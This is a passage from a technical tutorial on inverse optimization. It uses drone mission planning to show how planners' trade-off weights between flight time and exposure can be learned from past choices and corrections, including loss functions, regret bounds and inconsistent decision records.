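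On a graph of flight time against exposure, plans with the same weighted cost lie on a straight line. The software in effect slides this line towards lower cost for as long as it still touches a plan, and the last plan it touches is P or Q, depending on the slope. At 52 minutes of flight, the line joining P and Q is at 11 minutes of exposure. T has 14, so it lies on the higher-cost side of that line. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, call points like T *unsupported*. Such points are reasonable compromises, but a weighted sum may never select them. If drones could split themselves between plans, a blend of 40% P and 60% Q would beat T. Since they can't, T remains a real option even though the weighted sum doesn't select it.

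Fixed weights assume a constant exchange rate between flight time and exposure. A planner who prefers T to P accepts 12 more minutes of flight to avoid 6 minutes of exposure, a rate of 2 minutes of flight per minute of exposure. The same planner declines to fly 8 more minutes to avoid another 9 minutes of exposure, a rate of only 0.89. Both choices make sense if 20 minutes of exposure is dangerous and 14 is tolerable. Kitaoka points out that a less demanding method, which looks for weights whose best plan is at least as good as the planner's on every feature, also fails on such choices. Only T itself is as good as T on both features, and no weights select T.

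Klemenc and Scagliotti give an even simpler case, with a continuous set of options in which one goal improves by as much as the other worsens. Unequal weights always make one of the two extremes the best option, while equal weights make every option tie. Only equal weights fit someone who always prefers the middle, but with those weights the software could return any option.

Other forms of objective can account for plan T:

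- **A curved cost for exposure.** Squaring the exposure minutes isn't quite enough to make T optimal, but cubing them is, with a weight between about 0.0023 and 0.0031 per cubic minute.
- **Distance from an ideal.** The lowest flight time available is 40 and the lowest exposure is 5. One can measure how far each plan falls short of each of these values, weight the shortfalls and judge the plan by the larger one. With equal weights P scores 15, Q scores 20 and T scores 12, so T wins. This is the *weighted Chebyshev* method. Klemenc and Scagliotti also describe a family of methods that raise each shortfall to a power before adding them up. With squares, T is the best plan when the weight on exposure is between 1 and about 3.2 times the weight on flight time.
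- **A limit.** A planner who takes the fastest plan with no more than 15 minutes of exposure chooses T. Any limit from 14 minutes up to just below 20 gives the same result.
- **A priority order.** If flight time always comes first, P wins, and if exposure always comes first, Q wins. A strict order therefore can't explain T, but an order with some tolerance can. One example is to stay within 10 minutes of the lowest possible exposure and then minimise flight time.

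Powers of shortfalls suit inverse optimization because, for a fixed power, the cost is still a weighted sum and the cutting-plane method works as before. The Chebyshev method takes a maximum instead of a sum, so the inequalities are no longer linear in the weights. With either approach, adding a new plan can change the ideal and so reverse the order of two existing plans.

An analyst could add features until the choice fits. If P and Q left the target unwatched for 10 minutes and T did not, a weight of at least 1 on unwatched minutes would make T optimal at r = 2. The planner may well have chosen T for that reason. But every extra feature adds another weight to estimate from the data, and with enough features, some set of weights will explain almost any choice.

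A good fit doesn't show that the weighted sum is right, either. A planner who takes the fastest plan with at most 15 minutes of exposure would also have chosen Q in Mission 1 and R in Mission 2. The two choices are therefore consistent with a range of exchange rates and with having no exchange rate at all. In Mission 3, the planner with the limit would choose V. If the air defences moved so that V had 16 minutes of exposure, neither plan would meet the limit, but a weighted sum would still rank them.

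Pooling several people's decisions can also produce a record that no sensible weights explain. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example with two quantities that everyone wants to keep small. The feasible region is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). People choose points along one of the two lower edges, depending on which quantity matters more to them. If an analyst treats all these points as noisy copies of one decision, the best-fitting point is (0.375, 0.375), which is inside the triangle and optimal only when all the weights are zero. If the analyst requires a point on the boundary, the best fit becomes (0.5, 0.5) and both weights become −1, which would mean that people want more of both quantities. Pooling the past choices of cautious and hurried planners risks the same sort of error.

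### Choosing one answer from the range

Different rules for choosing one set of weights from the range can lead to different plans. The oldest rule chooses the weights closest to a prior guess. Gupta and Zhang defend it by arguing that most practical applications have a useful guess, from expert knowledge or a model of the underlying costs. If the staff have good reason to think r is about 2, their estimate is worth using. But if the guess is poor and falls outside the consistent set, the rule moves it to the edge of the set, where plans tie. Klemenc and Scagliotti show that plans with different features tie only at exceptional weights, and that with two features these amount to at most a countable number of ratios. Moving a poor guess to the edge puts it at one of these exceptional weights.

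Fatemi and colleagues give an example of how ties can prevent learning. An expert sets two controls, each anywhere from −1 to 1. The expert always sets the first to 1 and sets the second to −1 or 1 depending on the situation. Weights that count only the first control make all the expert's decisions optimal, but they make every other setting of the second control optimal too. The fit is perfect by one measure, even though the software has learned nothing about the second control.

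The *incentre* avoids this by choosing the weights furthest in angle from the boundary of the consistent set. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, who introduced it, require the planner's choice to beat each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two plans' features, then find the smallest weights that achieve this. Since each part of the boundary comes from a recorded choice, the incentre is least sensitive to small errors in the records. It is also fairly easy to compute when the alternatives can be listed. The same calculation can include a prior guess, so the two rules can be combined.

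In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) choose the *circumcentre*, the weights whose largest angle to any other consistent weights is as small as possible. They use it to limit *regret*, how much worse the software's plan is than the best plan under the planner's true weights. They prove that the circumcentre gives the best possible guarantee for a single new problem when the true weights could be anywhere in the consistent set and the problem could be the worst one for the software. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible regret, the guarantee equals the sine of that largest angle. For Missions 1 and 2, the angle is about 9.2 degrees, so regret is at most 0.16.

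With two features, the consistent set is a wedge, and its incentre and circumcentre both lie on the line that bisects it. With three or more features, the two centres can lie in different directions. For example, if the consistent set is a long, flat triangle once the scale is fixed, the smallest circle that encloses it has its centre on the longest side. The circumcentre can therefore lie on the boundary, where ties occur, while the incentre stays well inside. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that even checking how far a candidate is from the most distant consistent weights is NP-hard in general. They report that the incentre may do better in practice even when computing time is ignored.

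Both centres depend on angles, and angles depend on units. Here is what the rules recommend after Missions 1 and 2:

| Rule | r, in flight minutes per exposure minute | Plan in Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to a guess of 1 | 1.33 | U |
| Closest to a guess of 5 | 3 | V |
| Incentre or circumcentre, exposure in minutes | 1.91 | U |
| Incentre or circumcentre, exposure in seconds | 2.17 | V |

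Recording exposure in seconds changes the plan that the software returns, even though the planner, the drones and the air defences stay the same. Choosing the units is therefore part of choosing the rule, and a staff that uses either centre should do it deliberately, for example by dividing each feature by its typical spread.

Another option is to keep the whole range and assign probabilities within it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) starts from a prior distribution over weights of length 1 and updates it with each observed decision, producing a region that contains the true weights with a stated probability. In the paper's simulations, the regions contained the true weights about as often as they should, and shrank as decisions accumulated. If the planner never errs, the update for Missions 1 and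 2 removes every rate outside the range from 4/3 to 3. A prior that treats all directions as equally likely then gives a 56% chance that r is below 2, which means nearly even odds between U and V. A figure like that would be more useful to a commander than a single confident recommendation, but it depends on the prior and on the units. The method also applies only to convex problems, which excludes most assignments of whole drones.

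### How fast varied missions narrow the range

A new mission narrows the consistent set only if different weights in the set give different best plans. Mission 3 would narrow it, because choosing U would leave r between 4/3 and 2, and choosing V would leave it between 2 and 3. A mission in which avoiding each minute of exposure added 5/8 of a minute of flight would leave the range unchanged. Changing the available drones, the threats or the constraints helps because it changes the trade-offs the planner faces. Gupta and Zhang varied the constraints of the forward problem and reached reasonable predictions from relatively few experiments, particularly when they chose each experiment to be informative.

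For missions that arrive at random, Fatemi and colleagues prove how quickly predictions improve. Let d be the number of weights and N the number of observed missions, and choose the weights by a rule that always gives a single answer from the consistent set. With probability at least 1 − β, the chance that the planner's choice in a new mission is not optimal under those weights is at most

(2/N) × (d + ln(1/β)),

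provided that N is larger than 2(d + ln(1/β)). With five weights, 100 missions and β = 0.1, the limit is about 15%. With 1,000 missions it is about 1.5%.

This first guarantee allows ties, as in the example of the two controls. Fatemi and colleagues therefore prove a second guarantee for the incentre, with the same error limit, under which the planner's choice is the only optimal plan. The incentre made the fewest errors in simulations with 5, 10 and 20 weights. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, in general, no learning method can improve on the d/N rate by more than a constant factor.

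These guarantees cover the predictions, not the weights. If two features vary together in both the old and new missions, the predictions can be excellent while the weights remain unidentifiable. The theorem requires old and new missions to be drawn independently from the same distribution, so it does not apply when weights learned from routine patrols are used to predict plans for an operation against denser air defences. It also requires the planner to make no mistakes and to use an objective of the assumed form.

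The choice of rule matters more when missions are not assumed to arrive at random. Besbes and colleagues consider an opponent who picks missions to keep the software wrong for as long as possible. If the software recomputes the circumcentre after each mission, its total regret can grow in proportion to the number of missions. The opponent exploits cases where the circumcentre lies on the boundary of the consistent set by offering two plans that are almost tied at the circumcentre but clearly different under the true weights. The software picks the wrong plan, and the planner's choice then removes only a small part of the set.

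Besbes and colleagues fix this by enclosing the consistent set in a smoother, slightly larger cone and using that cone's centre. Total regret then grows no faster than d⁴ ln N, where N is the number of missions. Fatemi and colleagues cite later methods that reduce this bound to d ln N. A series of missions with only two plans each can produce the worst case, though it may be rare because an enemy who moves radars is presumably trying to hit drones, not mislead a learning algorithm.

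## What to do when planners are inconsistent

The guarantees so far assume a planner who never errs. One more mission is enough to break that assumption. In Mission 4 the same planner again had two feasible plans:

| | Flight minutes (F) | Exposure minutes (E) | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan W | 45 | 18 | chosen |
| Plan X | 57 | 6 | |

The planner chose W over a plan with 12 more minutes of flight and 12 fewer minutes of exposure. W has the lower weighted total only if 45 + 18r ≤ 57 + 6r, or r ≤ 1. But in Mission 1 the planner accepted 20 more minutes of flight to avoid 15 minutes of exposure, which requires r ≥ 4/3. No exchange rate satisfies both conditions, so the consistent set is empty and the cutting-plane algorithm stops without an answer.

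Plan T also left the set of possible weights empty, but that was because no weighted sum could explain a single sensible choice. Here each choice makes sense on its own, but the choices conflict with each other.

### Where the contradiction comes from

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, name three sources of noise in records of decisions: errors in the data, people who deviate from their own best decision, and a model whose form doesn't match how they decide. A more specific list is useful for records of old missions, because the right correction depends on the cause.

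The planner may have made a mistake, perhaps with only ten minutes left before take-off. Or the planner may never have found plan X. A planner facing a million possible assignments looks at only a handful, though this explanation seems odd in an example with two plans. If the planner never found X, choosing W shows only that the planner preferred it to the plans they looked at. Mission 4 then gives no evidence about X, and the range from 4/3 to 3 still holds.

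Priorities may also have changed. If the commander asked for speed after the first mission and before the second, both choices were right at the time, and an analyst should split the file by date. If a different person planned each mission, the analyst should split it by planner.

Finally, the file may lack a fact that affected the choice. Plan X might have sent a drone through unrecorded icing conditions or broken an unwritten local rule. Holani and colleagues deal with unwritten rules by learning both the objective and any extra restrictions the expert may be applying. This has the same drawback as adding features, since any choice can be explained by assuming enough unwritten rules.

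The feature values alone can't separate these causes, but dates, names, notes or a conversation with the planner sometimes can. It makes sense to treat the remaining inconsistency as error and look for weights that fit approximately only after checking these sources.

### Three ways to fit approximately

The *suboptimality loss* of an observed plan is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best plan available, both under the weights being tested:

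loss(w) = w·f(observed) − lowest w·f(x) over all feasible plans x.

It is zero if the planner's choice was optimal under those weights. For Mission 1 it is 20 − 15r when r is below 4/3, for Mission 2 it is 10r − 30 when r is above 3, and for Mission 4 it is 12r − 12 when r is above 1. Mission 3 adds nothing, because the file doesn't include a planner's choice for it yet.

| r | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 4 | Total |
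|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The total is smallest at r = 4/3, where the planner's choices are worse than the best plans by the equivalent of 4 flight minutes, compared with 5 at r = 1. The estimate fits the choice in Mission 1 rather than the one in Mission 4 because Mission 1 had 15 minutes of exposure at stake and Mission 4 had 12. The method in effect treats the Mission 4 choice as the mistake because contradicting it gives the smaller total.

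Dixit and colleagues chose this loss for the planners at Dow, whose decisions they expected to depart from the optimum because of uncertainty and operational rules of thumb. It suits whole-number problems because it can be computed using only the forward solver. A variant divides the loss by the cost of the best plan. At r = 1, Q costs 8.3% more than P, and at r = 4/3, W costs 6.2% more than X, so r = 4/3 again gives the smaller loss.

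The total loss is made of straight segments, so it always has a minimum at a rate where options tie in some mission. Because of the tie at 4/3, the software may still return P in Mission 1. Squaring each loss before adding, as in ordinary regression, moves the answer to about 1.20. At that rate the software returns P in Mission 1 and X in Mission 4, so it reproduces neither of the two conflicting choices.

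A *decision loss* ignores cost and measures how far the software's plan is from the planner's. In flight and exposure minutes, the straight-line distance between P and Q is 25, and between W and X it is 17. When r is below 1, the software gets only Mission 1 wrong, for a total loss of 25. Between 1 and 4/3 it gets both missions wrong, for a loss of 42. From 4/3 to 3 it gets only Mission 4 wrong, so every rate in that range gives the same loss of 17. The decision loss is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, rather than gradually like the suboptimality loss. Distance can also misrepresent how good a plan is, because two very different assignments can have almost the same cost, and swapping one pair of drones can be a disaster.

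*Probabilistic choice models* represent the planner's errors explicitly. In the most common one, the logit model, the planner chooses plan x with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost(x)). At β = 0 the planner picks at random, and when β is large the planner almost always picks the best plan. With two plans and β = 0.1, a planner chooses a plan that is 10 flight-minute equivalents worse about 27% of the time, and one that is 30 worse about 5% of the time.

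The analyst then looks for the r and β that make the recorded choices most likely. For Missions 1, 2 and 4 these are r ≈ 1.22 and β ≈ 0.10. The fitted model gives the planner a 46% chance of choosing Q, 86% of choosing R and 43% of choosing W. The probabilities of the two conflicting choices, Q and W, are close to 50%, which is about as much as three missions can support. If β is fixed at a very high value, the best r moves back to 4/3, because each log-probability is then roughly −β times the suboptimality loss.

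The logit model assumes that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. This is plausible for a planner who weighs two options in a hurry, but less so for one who never thought of plan X, since people can overlook an excellent plan as easily as a mediocre one. The probabilities also depend on the list of alternatives. Adding ten trivial variants of X would change the estimate of r, because each variant would take a share of the probability, even though the planner's real options had not changed. Computing the probabilities also requires summing over every feasible plan, whereas the suboptimality loss needs only the optimal one.

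### Which estimates converge to the true weights

Whether a longer file fixes the problem depends on the loss. Suppose a planner's true exchange rate is 2 flight minutes per exposure minute, and the planner picks the wrong plan in one mission out of ten, at random. Each mission offers a detour that avoids 10 minutes of exposure, and the extra flight time is spread evenly across missions between 0 and 6 minutes per exposure minute avoided. As the file grows, the rate r with the smallest suboptimality loss settles at 2.2, so more missions won't remove the error. Two thirds of the detours take more than 2 flight minutes per exposure minute, so two thirds of the mistakes are detours the planner should have skipped, and a higher r reduces the loss from those mistakes. If the range were 0 to 4, unwarranted and missed detours would balance and the estimate would be right.

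Choosing the rate that leaves the fewest mismatched plans gives 2 in both cases. For choices between two plans, this method works as long as the planner is right more than half the time at every price.

Aswani and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for convex problems. They separate two goals. An estimator is *risk consistent* if its predictions become as good as the model allows when data accumulate, and *estimation consistent* if its weights converge to the true ones. Minimising the squared distance between observed and predicted decisions achieves the second goal under an identifiability condition with three parts:

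- The noise averages zero, has finite variance and is independent of the situation and of the true optimum.
- Any wrong weights predict a different decision in some situations that actually occur.
- Ties between optimal decisions almost never happen.

They need less for the first goal, though their guarantee is weaker when the objective allows ties. They also show that two popular methods, which minimise violations of optimality conditions, achieve neither goal. They explain that noise disturbs the decision, while these methods measure error in the objective and the constraints. One of the two methods uses a *variational inequality* loss, which Chan and colleagues note equals the suboptimality loss for linear problems.

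This argument for decision losses applies only partly to drones. The proof covers convex problems, which excludes most assignments of whole drones. It also requires noise that averages out to zero. An optimal assignment usually sits at a corner of the feasible region, with every other feasible plan to one side of it, so a planner's feasible mistakes can't meet this condition. The condition fits errors in recording choices better than errors in making them. Aswani and colleagues also prove that their problem is NP-hard, and one of their two algorithms, which searches a grid of candidate weights, is practical for at most four or five parameters.

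The suboptimality loss has its own guarantee, a bound by Bertsimas and co-authors that Chan and colleagues report. The expected loss on new decisions exceeds the average loss on the old ones by at most a term that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Staff could use this to bound how far from optimal in objective value the planner's future choices will look under the learned weights, but the bound doesn't show that the weights are the planner's.

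A few bizarre records can distort any average. One remedy, which Chan and colleagues attribute to Shahmoradi and Lee, is to choose a share of the records, say 90%, and minimise the largest loss within that share. With a share of two thirds, two of Missions 1, 2 and 4 fit perfectly at any rate up to 1 and at any rate from 4/3 to 3. The method protects against an outlier but doesn't identify which of two missions is the outlier.

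### Measuring the inconsistency itself

Economists have long measured how far a person's choices depart from any stable preference. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when basket B is 5% cheaper, and another day buys B when A is 20% cheaper. The first purchase suggests the shopper prefers A, but the second suggests the opposite. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the largest number e, at most 1, for which some stable preference ranks every chosen basket at least as high as all baskets costing at most e times its price. For this shopper it is 0.95, because ignoring savings of up to 5% is enough to remove the contradiction.

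Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of waste. A score of 0.9 means that the shopper could have reached the same satisfaction for about 10% less on at least one occasion, and could never have saved much more than that. The index is popular partly because it is easy to calculate. A computer tries values of e and checks each for contradictions. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), some alternatives have no known algorithm that is sure to stay fast as the data grow.

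Missions have no prices or budgets, so Afriat's index doesn't apply directly. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) runs into a similar difficulty because the index shrinks every budget towards a fixed origin, which requires that more is always better. The paper instead uses the *Houtman–Maks index*, the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another. This share is two thirds for Missions 1, 2 and 4, and with two features it is easy to compute by varying r across its range.

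We can also build a rough version of Afriat's index for plans. At r ≈ 1.19, both Q and W cost about 3.5% more than the best plan, and no other rate brings the worse of the two below that, so the score is about 0.97. This score is stricter than Afriat's because it allows only weighted sums. It also depends on mission length, so adding an hour of unavoidable flight to every plan would raise it even if the planner's behaviour stayed the same.

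Chan and colleagues proposed a goodness-of-fit measure for a single decision in a linear problem, the *coefficient of complementarity*. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the weights with the smallest error maximise it. As with R² in regression, adding variables to the model never lowers it, so a high value may be due to the size of the model rather than the planner's consistency.

A planner who is consistent in a classroom exercise may not be consistent on a night shift. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket customers with 22 investment choices the same people made in an experiment. The two sets of consistency scores were uncorrelated on all four indices used. Scores for different tasks within an experiment correlated moderately, and supermarket choices tended to be more random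 than experimental ones.

### When two planners share one file

Suppose a cautious planner with r = 2.5 and a hurried one with r = 0.8 both plan Missions 1 to 4, without errors:

| | Cautious (r = 2.5) | Hurried (r = 0.8) | Average (r = 1.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1 | Q | P | Q |
| Mission 2 | R | R | R |
| Mission 3 | V | U | U |
| Mission 4 | X | W | X |

The average planner makes the cautious planner's choice in Missions 1 and 4 and the hurried planner's choice in Mission 3, and no one on the staff plans this way. The average also depends on how the weights are scaled. Scaling each planner's two weights to add up to 1 before averaging gives r = 1.38 instead of 1.65.

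Pooling the eight choices and minimising the suboptimality loss gives a different value again, r = 4/3. If the hurried planner had contributed three times as many plans, the best fit would drop to r = 1, so the learned preference depends on how many plans each planner contributed. An analyst who saw only the pooled data might also conclude that one person was making many mistakes, when two people were each following a clear policy.

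The obvious solution is to record who made each plan and estimate each person's weights separately, which leaves less data for each estimate. If the planners' names are missing, an analyst can try to sort the plans into groups. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work that fits one representative optimal decision to each cluster of a mixed population. With either approach, the commander still has to decide whose weights the software should use.

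### When a model of the planner beats the planner

So far, a good fit has meant one that reproduces the planner's choices. That is the right aim for predicting the planner's next choice. It is less clearly right for software that recommends plans, because the software should not repeat the planner's mistakes.

There is an old argument that a model of a person's decisions should do better than the person. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, Bowman (1963) studied production and employment scheduling, took the coefficients of decision rules from managers' past decisions instead of from a cost model, and tested the idea on half a dozen cases. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, summarized the theory as saying that managers decide well on average but their decisions can vary a lot. A rule that captures the average removes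 this variation. At an electronics firm, Kunreuther found that such a rule did considerably better than the manager's initial production plans, which were made with limited information about future sales.

Psychologists found the same pattern in prediction when they fitted a linear model to an expert's judgments and used the model in place of the expert, a method they called *bootstrapping*. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews the evidence. In one study, psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and every judge's model predicted better than the judge. In another, the models were more accurate than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis. In the one published exception Dawes knew of, 43 loan officers predicting bankruptcies classified 74% of firms correctly, and their models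 72%. After another researcher rescaled some heavily skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers.

The *lens model equation* shows when this should happen. It splits a judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgments and outcomes, into parts:

accuracy = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²)

Here R<sub>e</sub> is how well a linear model can predict the outcome, R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the judge follows a linear policy, G is how well that policy matches the best linear one, and C measures valid knowledge that the linear models miss. The model of the judge has accuracy G × R<sub>e</sub>. It avoids the loss from R<sub>s</sub>, which is below 1 for any inconsistent judge, but it also omits whatever C contributed. With G = 0.8, R<sub>e</sub> = 0.7 and R<sub>s</sub> = 0.8, the model's accuracy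 is 0.56, and that of a judge with no extra knowledge (C = 0) is 0.45. The judge is more accurate than the model once C exceeds about 0.26.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) applied this equation in a meta-analysis whose first database held 35 studies. Overall, models predicted better than judges. Using a model raised the correlation with the outcome by 0.07 for nuclear medicine physicians who estimated the risk of coronary disease, but lowered it by 0.08 for managers who predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed. Models did better when the outcome was objective. The meta-analysis found no clear evidence that the judge's expertise mattered.

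The gain doesn't show that the judge's weights were good. In Dawes's own data on graduate admissions, the committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with later success, a figure based on only 23 students. A model with equal weights on three standardised measures reached 0.48. Dawes's earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argues that even random linear models are superior to real judges. If so, much of the benefit comes from combining sensible features the same way every time. For planning software, equal weights on standardised features are therefore worth comparing with learned ones.

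A model also reproduces any error the judge makes consistently. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) recounts a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another and the model matched their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with actual yield because the experts gave too much weight to ear length. Such systematic error is indistinguishable from a preference. In *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment*, Remus (1978) therefore treated erratic and biased decisions separately in a business game.

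In these studies, judgments could eventually be checked against grades, bankruptcies or corn yields. Drone planning has no such check, because the correct number of flight minutes to spend on avoiding a minute of exposure depends partly on what the commander wants. Averaging out a planner's slips should still help, but showing that the result is better than the planner requires a standard other than later outcomes.

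### Looking for plans at least as good on every feature

One possible standard does not require knowing the weights. A plan is better than the planner's at any positive exchange rate between flight time and exposure if it has less of one and no more of the other. Kitaoka's outperformance method builds on this standard by looking for weights whose best plan, in every mission, is at least as good as the planner's on every feature.

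Suppose the planner in Mission 1 chose the right general route but drew it carelessly, flying a version of Q with 60 minutes of flight and 9 of exposure. The suboptimality loss is then 8 at r = 2 and 5.3 at r = 4/3, where it is smallest. Minimizing this loss lowers the estimate of r, because a lower r puts less weight on the wasted exposure. Kitaoka calls the resulting weights compromise weights.

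Kitaoka's loss replaces the planner's plan with the cheapest plan that is at least as good on every feature:

outperformance loss(w) = lowest cost among plans at least as good as the observed one − lowest cost among all feasible plans.

For the careless route, the replacement is Q. The loss is 5 at r = 1 and zero at every rate from 4/3 upwards, so the wasted 4 minutes no longer affect the estimate. The software computes the new term by solving the forward problem again, with the planner's own feature values as limits. One of Kitaoka's algorithms alternates between finding the best replacement for each plan under the current weights and fitting new weights as if the planner had chosen the replacements. It stops after finitely many rounds if each fit is exact, but it may stop at weights that aren't the best. If the loss is zero when it stops, no other weights have a lower loss.

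Kitaoka compared the two losses in five experiments: a synthetic packing problem, synthetic scheduling on one machine, a choice of films based on real ratings, and two selections of research papers based on real citations. Each experiment tested both losses with three optimisation algorithms, and the new loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. It improved results most in the packing problem, where Kitaoka made the observed decisions by randomly degrading optimal ones. With 20 weights and the simplest algorithm, the new loss led to solutions that matched or beat every observed decision on every feature in 98% of runs, compared with 16% for the suboptimality loss. With 100 weights, the figures were 76% and 0%. The new loss did worse only once, also in the packing problem, with an algorithm that probably had too little computing time to converge.

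These results are promising for careless planners, but Kitaoka tested both losses on the decisions used for learning and scored them by how far the software's solutions fell short of those decisions, which is what the new loss targets. If the learned weights succeed on every observed decision, a theoretical limit applies to the failure rate on new ones. With 1,000 missions, two features and two plans per mission, the failure rate is at most about 6% with 90% confidence. With five features and a million possible plans, the limit is 51%, too loose to be of much use.

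The method can correct for plans that wasted something, but not for a planner who made incompatible trade-offs, so it can't resolve the conflict between Missions 1 and 4. No other available plan is at least as good as Q on both features, and the same is true of W. The outperformance loss therefore equals the suboptimality loss, and the answer is again r = 4/3 with a total of 4. The method fails on plan T for a similar reason.

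A loss of zero can also be uninformative about the planner's priorities. For example, a planner might pick 5 of 20 sites to watch, where each site has its own weight. If the weights are all equal, every selection ties, so the loss is zero whatever the planner chose. Kitaoka proves that equal weights always give zero loss for a wider class of such problems.

The approach also depends on the list of features. The route with 4 extra minutes of exposure looks careless if the data include only flight time and exposure. But if the planner chose it to avoid a village, the plan that scores better on those two features would send the drone over the village.

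## Learning from corrections to a proposed plan

Planning software already in use produces a second kind of record. It proposes a plan, and the planner either accepts it or makes an edit, called a *correction*. A finished plan is evidence against every feasible alternative only if the planner considered them all. When planners make a correction, they have seen the proposal and preferred something else, so they have compared at least those two plans.

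Suppose a planner with r = 2.5 receives plan P as a proposal and changes it by sending drone A by the longer route, leaving drone B alone. The result is plan T from Mission 1, which costs 87 at that rate, compared with 90 for P. Swapping the drones would have given plan Q, which costs 72.5, but the planner didn't look for that bigger change. If an analyst assumes that T is the planner's best plan, r must be at least 2 and at most 8/9, which is impossible. Comparing T only with P requires just that r be at least 2, which is true of this planner.

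### From an edit to new weights

Suppose the staff installed the software with a weight of 1 on both flight time and exposure, without consulting the old missions. In Mission 3 it proposes plan U, which costs 55 under these weights, and the planner changes it to V, which costs 65. The simplest way to learn from the edit is

w ← w + η(f(proposed) − f(corrected)),

where η is the *step size*. A feature that the planner reduced gains weight, and a feature that the planner allowed to grow loses weight. V has 20 more minutes of flight than U and 10 fewer minutes of exposure, so the step is −20η for flight time and +10η for exposure:

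| Step size η | New weights (flight, exposure) | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 and 1.1 | 1.375 | software still proposes U |
| 0.025 | 0.5 and 1.25 | 2.5 | fits Missions 1 to 3 |
| 0.03 | 0.4 and 1.3 | 3.25 | contradicts Mission 2 |
| 0.06 | −0.2 and 1.6 | – | software seeks out longer flights |

Any step between 0.02 and about 0.0286 fits the first three missions. The choice in Mission 4, which requires r to be at most 1, conflicts with all of them.

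If the edit was an improvement, the step is always less than 90 degrees from the direction that leads from the current weights to the true ones. This is because the software proposed U for its lower objective value under the current weights, while the planner preferred V for its lower objective value under the true weights. A short enough step therefore brings the weights closer to the true ones, but the edit doesn't determine how short the step must be.

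One option is to change the weights no more than the edit requires. A *passive-aggressive* update does nothing if the corrected plan already beats the proposal by a chosen margin, and otherwise makes the smallest change that achieves the margin. With no margin, the smallest change for Mission 3 has η = 0.02, which gives r = 2 and leaves U and V tied. A margin of 2.5 gives η = 0.025. The update applies the rule of staying closest to a prior guess to one edit at a time, and like that rule, it stops at a tie when there is no margin. It may not be worth the extra work. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, tried such updates with experts who make only small local improvements, and found no significant gain over the simple update.

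The step size η can also reflect how much the staff trust the starting weights. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) derives the same update for a robot arm that people push off its planned path. The derivation puts a bell-shaped prior around the starting weights, and η is the variance of that prior. Staff who are fairly sure of their starting weights should therefore take small steps.

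### When the edit only improves the plan

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presents a theory of learning from imperfect edits. In *coactive learning*, the user returns something better than the proposal, but not necessarily the best option available. For example, a customer might ignore the recommended film and rent a better one after a short browse. The theory describes each edit by α, the share of the possible improvement it achieves. Changing P to T at r = 2.5 saves 3 units out of a possible 17.5, so α is about 0.17.

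Regret again measures how much worse the proposal is than the best plan under the planner's true weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims start from zero weights, apply the update after every mission and prove that after N missions

average regret ≤ (sum of ξ) / (αN) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√N).

Here R is the largest norm of any plan's feature vector, ‖w*‖ is the norm of the true weights, and ξ is the amount by which an edit falls short of the share α. Edits that make the plan worse therefore add to the first term.

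Each proposal was the best plan under the current weights, so the length of the weight vector grows at most in proportion to √N. Each improvement moves the vector in the direction of the true weights by exactly the amount the planner gained. If the planner kept making large improvements, the vector would have to grow faster than √N, so the proof bounds how much the planner still has left to fix.

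This limit can be loose. If the features and weights are scaled so that R and ‖w*‖ are 1, the worst possible regret in a mission is 2. After 100 missions with perfect edits, the average regret is at most 0.2. With α = 0.17, the limit after 100 missions is about 1.2, and it takes about 14,000 missions to reach 0.1. If the planner makes harmful edits at a constant rate, the limit's first term never shrinks.

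Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's corrections improve a proposal, using records of 16 students who each answered ten questions with a search engine. They treated clicks as edits by moving every clicked result to the top of the list, and five assessors judged the relevance of the results. The edited list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, with no change in most of the rest. The edits stayed reliable when the researchers gave some students the results in reverse order. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied the method to robot movements and required only that edits improve the movement on average.

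### Regret over a long run of missions

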